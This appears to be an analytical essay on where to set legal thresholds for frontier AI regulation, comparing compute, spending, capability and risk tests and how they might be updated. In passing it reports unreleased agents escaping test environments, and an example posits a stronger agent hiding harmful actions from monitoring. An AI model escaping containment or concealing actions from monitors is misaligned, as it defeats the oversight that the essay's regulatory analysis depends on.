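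Events in 2026 support looking at the whole company, not only its released models. In July, unreleased agents escaped from OpenAI's test environments. Anthropic based its November decision about automated research on the company's overall rate of progress, so a regulator who looked only at its newest model would have missed the reason for concern. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that an auditor who examines one component in isolation can reach the wrong conclusion about the whole organisation.

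Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that developers would find a financial threshold harder to avoid through engineering. A developer can stay below a compute threshold by distilling a larger model or moving work from training to inference, and may end up with a better product, whereas staying below a spending threshold requires it to spend less or falsify its accounts. The FRONTIER Act closes some obvious loopholes by counting affiliated companies together and by counting spending whether a company books it as a cost or an investment. A start-up could still get free computing power from a partner that isn't formally an affiliate.

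Four hypothetical companies show where these thresholds succeed and fail. The last column applies the FRONTIER Act's lower spending test, $1 billion over three years, without a compute threshold.

| Company | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | AI spending over three years | State laws | FRONTIER Act (July) | Spending test alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm that distils a strong model | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | $20 million | $60 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
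| Rich retailer with a weak model | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | $50 billion | $1.5 billion | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Laboratory with investors but no sales | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | None | $4 billion | Basic duties | Basic duties | Covered |
| Leading laboratory with efficient methods | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | $8 billion | $12 billion | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

Covering the retailer is a fairly harmless mistake. It can afford an audit, and the main drawback is that a regulator with few experts has to spend some of their time on a program that recommends shoes. Revenue alone would be a worse test because it would also cover rich companies that spend almost nothing on AI.

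The small firm is a more serious problem. If its model inherited the hacking ability of the one it learned from, every American threshold in the table would miss it, and a spending test would miss it by a wide margin. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 tried to prevent this by also covering distilled versions of frontier models that cost more than $5 million in compute. California's definition, which New York has since adopted, doesn't mention distillation. In the EU, the Commission could still designate the firm's model because of its abilities.

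Entity thresholds could address this indirectly. The firm needs a strong model to learn from, and a large developer probably made it. The law could require that developer to watch for customers who collect huge numbers of answers, and to cut them off. This might work reasonably well if the model is closed, but if its weights are public, the firm can run it on its own computers and collect as many answers as it likes.

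*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the gap for laboratories without sales the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 post and later founded a company to build superintelligence without selling products first. The Great American AI Act would have exempted such a laboratory entirely, because it covered only companies with $50 million in revenue. The paper credits the FRONTIER Act with fixing this, but the fix is only partial because the higher tiers still require revenue as well as spending. A laboratory that spent $4 billion and sold nothing would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework or an audit.

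The last company in the table is the most worrying, and Kaplan thinks a real developer could be in its position. It is at the frontier and spends billions, but it would have no obligations under any of the three state laws because none of its training runs exceeds 10^26 FLOP. Under these laws, a developer's size matters only if it has crossed the compute threshold. Laws that applied to developers crossing either a compute or a spending threshold would cover both laboratories, but they would also cover the retailer and still miss the small firm.

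## Where to place the line and how to move it

Every legal threshold burdens some developers whose models are harmless and leaves some dangerous models unexamined. Moving the threshold mostly trades one error for the other, since a lower threshold covers more dangerous models but also many more harmless ones. The best place for it depends on how much harm each error does, and therefore on what the law requires of the developers it covers.

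### The cost of each mistake

Scrutinising a model is worthwhile when

probability of severe harm × harm that scrutiny would avert > cost of scrutiny

Suppose, with invented numbers, that severe harm from a model would cost $10 billion. Requiring the developer to test the model and report the results would cost $1 million and avert a fifth of the harm, or $2 billion. Testing is then worthwhile if the probability of severe harm is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Requiring a licence as well would cost another $100 million, mostly because useful products would arrive later, and avert another $4 billion of harm. The licence is worthwhile only if the probability is above 2.5%, or one in 40.

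To turn these probabilities into thresholds, suppose a model scoring 50 on some capability scale has a 0.01% chance of causing the harm, and every ten extra points make the harm ten times as likely.

| Duty (invented numbers) | Cost | Harm averted | Break-even probability | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting | $1 million | $2 billion | 0.05% | 57 |
| Licence, in addition | $100 million | $4 billion | 2.5% | 74 |

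Testing every model that scores 57 would pay for itself, even though 1,999 of every 2,000 would never cause the disaster. The harmlessness of most covered models is therefore a weak objection to a cheap duty like testing, though a strong one to a licence. OpenAI's founders had a good reason in 2023 to want licences only above a high threshold, but that reason doesn't apply to test reports.

Nobody knows the real probabilities. If the estimates in the example were ten times too low, both thresholds should fall by ten points. They would still be 17 points apart, because the gap depends only on the costs and benefits of the two duties. Legislators can therefore be more confident in setting the threshold for a licence above the one for a test report than in choosing a level for either.

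The burden of scrutiny also depends on how many models the law covers. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist organisations that assess frontier AI safety employed only a few hundred people. They warn that a threshold that suddenly creates a lot of demand for audits could encourage auditors to churn out poor ones, and that small start-ups might give up on a product if they couldn't afford an audit. One remedy they suggest is to let regulators with technical expertise grant quick exemptions.

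The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a 0.01% chance of losing $1 trillion. Some regulators give more weight to large disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, where the limit for an accident that kills ten people is one in 100,000 a year, and the limit for one that kills 1,000 is one in a billion. An accident with 100 times as many deaths has to be 10,000 times less likely. A legislature that took the same view of AI would set a lower threshold for help with pathogens than the formula implies.

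### Above, at or below the frontier

Heim and Koessler describe three positions for a compute threshold. A threshold above the frontier covers only the next generation of models, whose abilities nobody has seen. It burdens few developers, but it exempts every existing model, even if one later proves to have a dangerous ability. A threshold at the frontier also covers the best current models, so a government can check what developers claim about them. A threshold below the frontier adds a margin of safety but causes the most false alarms. In 2024 they considered this lowest threshold very cautious, though they thought it could become justified if society adapted too slowly to more capable models.

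A fixed number can drift from one position to another, as 10^26 FLOP did between 2023 and 2026.

Heim and Koessler also advise regulators to judge the finished system rather than the pretrained model, and perhaps to leave a tenfold buffer for later improvements. If models trained with 10^26 FLOP seem dangerous, that buffer would put the threshold at 10^25. They cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, a range that includes the tenfold buffer. They did not expect post-training to let a model overtake others with far more pretraining, but that looks less certain after o3 outperformed GPT-4.5.

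Legislators can set more than one threshold. In the invented example, a single threshold for all the rules would add $101 million in costs as soon as a developer crossed it, giving the developer a strong reason to stay just below. With two thresholds, crossing the first would add only $1 million.

Nuclear regulators have long sorted risks into tiers. In Britain, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries, operators must keep reducing risks in the middle tier until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Koessler and colleagues quote critics who find this standard vague and think it can stifle innovation.

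Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of AI audit. Frontier developers in general would start at the lowest, which matches the best current practice. Those closest to the state of the art would soon move to the second, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. The top two levels aren't technically possible yet. But each level gives companies and regulators another boundary to argue about.

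### Separate jobs for compute, capability and risk

Finding out what a model can do is a different task from deciding how much danger the public should accept, so Koessler and colleagues would use different kinds of thresholds for different decisions. A compute threshold would pick out models worth examining. Under a capability threshold, a developer whose model had a dangerous ability would have to add safeguards before going ahead. A risk threshold would define what is acceptable by setting a limit on how likely and how severe the harm may be.

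A regulator can derive the capability threshold from the risk threshold. It first states the acceptable risk, then maps the steps that lead from a capability to the harm, and works out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit.

Hacking makes a convenient example, again with invented numbers. Suppose the regulator will accept an extra chance of one in 1,000 each year that attackers use a particular model to black out a city. Fifty groups would each try once a year. Even when the model is good enough to break into a well-protected network, the grid's own security staff stop 99 attacks out of 100. Then, for small risks,

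added risk per year ≈ 50 × model's success rate in tests × 0.01

Without safeguards, the model reaches the limit at a success rate of 0.2%, so the developer would need safeguards from that point. If those safeguards keep 98% of the groups from using the model this way, the success rate can be as high as 10% before the developer needs better ones. The publisher of an open-weight model could not release a model with a success rate above 0.2%, because users can remove its safeguards. If the grid's staff improved enough to stop 999 attacks out of 1,000, an open-weight model could have a success rate of up to 2%, and the closed model would be acceptable even at 100%.

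By this method, the right capability threshold depends on who wants to attack, how well the safeguards work and how good the defences are. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster without estimating how likely that is, which can make their thresholds too strict.

The method is weak because every input is a guess. Assuming 500 groups instead of 50 would make the capability thresholds ten times lower. A company also has an incentive to guess low, although a regulator could make this harder by asking different experts to estimate each step. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform but not determine capability thresholds for now.

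A regulator also has to say whether the limit applies to each model or to all of them together. Ten models that each add a risk of one in 1,000 together add about one in 100. American rocket regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure, and later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

Other industries offer no obvious risk limit to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. They think regulators have a better claim than companies to set the limit for AI, because much of the harm would fall on people outside those companies.

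### A fixed ability or a distance from the best

A success rate of 10% is an absolute threshold because it stays the same whatever other models can do. A relative threshold moves with the best model, as in Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks.

Small firms soon reach any absolute threshold. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of about 8.3 a year. Matching a model that cost $70 million to train would cost about $8.4 million after one year and $1 million after two. Many start-ups and some open-source projects could afford that. In 2023, OpenAI's founders wanted to spare such developers from stricter rules.

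A relative threshold exempts developers who are far enough behind, but it also stops covering dangerous abilities over time. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, it passed a fixed threshold of 160 about a year earlier. A new model that scored 160 in November 2026 would then be about to fall outside a one-year threshold, no matter how dangerous a legislature had once considered that level.

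Publicly available models probably passed 160 in the spring or summer of 2026. Epoch AI put GPT-5.2 Pro at 154 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 159 in April 2026. But the margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro ran from about 156 to 167, so a regulator couldn't have been sure whether it was above or below 160.

The number of points a one-year threshold represents depends on the pace of progress. At the slower rate, a year's lag equals 14 points, but the best score rose by about 20 points in the 11 months after GPT-5.2 Pro. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would create the opposite problem, leaving very few systems within a year of the best.

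### How soon open-weight models catch up

An absolute threshold would affect open-weight developers within months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. If that lag held, a developer would release an open-weight model as capable as Fable 5.2 in about March 2027.

The lag depends on what testers measure. *How far behind are open models* put it at roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. In hacking, it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in June 2026 that the general lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

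All these lags are shorter than a year, so a one-year threshold would cover the leading open-weight developers too. This is partly an advantage. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, so the first open release of a dangerous ability matters most, and a one-year threshold would cover it as long as the lag stayed below a year. To exempt the leading open models, legislators would have to cover only systems less than about four months behind the best. If progress continued, the strongest model in the world would then become exempt about four months after its release.

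GLM-5.3's hacking ability is a good example of one that stays dangerous as it ages. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, the model studied security patches that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Its hacking score matched that of the best closed models of about March or April 2026, so a one-year threshold on that scale would stop covering new models of its level in the spring of 2027. The same technique will still work then unless Firefox users are getting their patches faster.

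Someone who favours a relative threshold can reply that another model like GLM-5.3 adds little danger when anyone can already download the original. That is fair for later open models, but not for an ability that only closed models have, behind safeguards. The argument is also stronger for hacking than for biology, because vaccines take longer to develop than software patches.

Relative thresholds make most sense for finding unknown dangers, which will usually appear first in the best general-purpose models, while absolute thresholds make more sense for dangers researchers have already identified. A law could require broad testing of every model less than a year behind the best, and safeguards for any model with a named dangerous ability, whatever its age. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar approach to deciding which systems need audits, with one threshold for general capability and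 others for specific risks. The thresholds for specific risks would also cover a specialised model that does badly on general benchmarks.

Such a law would burden some of the small firms and open-source projects that OpenAI wanted to exempt. But a firm would face the costly duties only if its model had one of the named abilities, and its size would then be a poor reason to exempt it.

### Limits relative to people

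Altman and Brockman instead propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

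Altman and Brockman's plan has an advantage over a threshold defined by distance from the best model. That threshold rises whenever any company builds a stronger model, even if nobody has learned to control it. Under their plan, better safeguards would be a reason to raise the limit, but a competitor's progress would not.

Suppose monitoring catches 99% of one AI agent's harmful actions but only 90% of a stronger agent's, because the stronger agent is better at hiding them. If each agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions a year, 10 of the weaker agent's will get through, compared with 100 of the stronger agent's. A limit tied to monitoring would restrict the stronger agent until its developer could catch 99% of its harmful actions too.

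OpenAI's suggested yardstick, perplexity, fits this plan poorly, because the score doesn't compare a model with people or show whether they can monitor it.

The proposal also includes no number. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to one that didn't. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Both men signed the 2023 post, so they have proposed two important thresholds, three and a half years apart, without specifying either.

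Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a fair criticism of the plan as it stands, because a company that judged its own safeguards could approve itself every time. But it is too harsh on the principle, which would require developers to prove their safeguards before they proceed, much as a licence does.

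OpenAI's experience supports having an outside enforcer, because a company that loses business by waiting shouldn't be the one to decide whether it has waited long enough. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

### Who could move a threshold

Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, but they are slow. If a bill takes 18 months to pass and take effect, and training efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers will then need only about one-fifteenth as much compute to reach a given ability (6^1.5 ≈ 14.7).

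An agency can act faster. Heim and Koessler recommend that officials review a compute threshold at least every couple of months. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold, though it was still 10^25 FLOP in December 2026. An agency can also lose its powers. President Biden's order told the Commerce Secretary to update the American threshold regularly, but that duty ended when President Trump revoked the order. Agencies also get much of their information from the companies they regulate, which gives those companies influence over where the threshold goes.

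Even a capable agency can set the threshold badly if the law gives it poor criteria for changing it. The AI Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for a change. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper computing lets more developers reach 10^25 FLOP but doesn't make a model trained with that amount any more dangerous. The Act leaves out two reasons they consider crucial: better knowledge of which models are risky, and changes in how well society can cope with them. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, at most by the same factor as the gain in efficiency. Stronger defences are a reason to lower it more slowly, or to raise it.

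Setting the threshold by an automatic formula would avoid both legislative delay and lobbying over each change. Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. That threshold would have risen about 45-fold in three and a half years, from about 2 × 10^24 FLOP with GPT-4 to about 9 × 10^25 with GPT-6 Astra, even though better methods were letting developers do more with each FLOP. One company could also change every developer's duties by using 10^28 FLOP to train a mediocre model, which would raise the threshold to 10^27 and exempt even GPT-6 Astra.

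A formula could lower the threshold by a fixed factor each year instead, but researchers disagree about the right factor. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that fell sixfold a year would be about 5 × 10^23 after three years, close to the compute used for GPT-3 in 2020. At the older estimate of a factor of 2.7 a year, it would be 5 × 10^24. Heim and Koessler think regulators should be able to override any formula.

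A legislature could set the acceptable risk and name the dangers in law, have an agency decide which abilities and test results correspond to those dangers, and use a formula to adjust the compute filter between reviews. The law would also have to specify what happens if the agency misses a review. Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, a developer could release its model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. A legislature that worried more about missing dangerous models could instead let the threshold keep falling until the agency acted.
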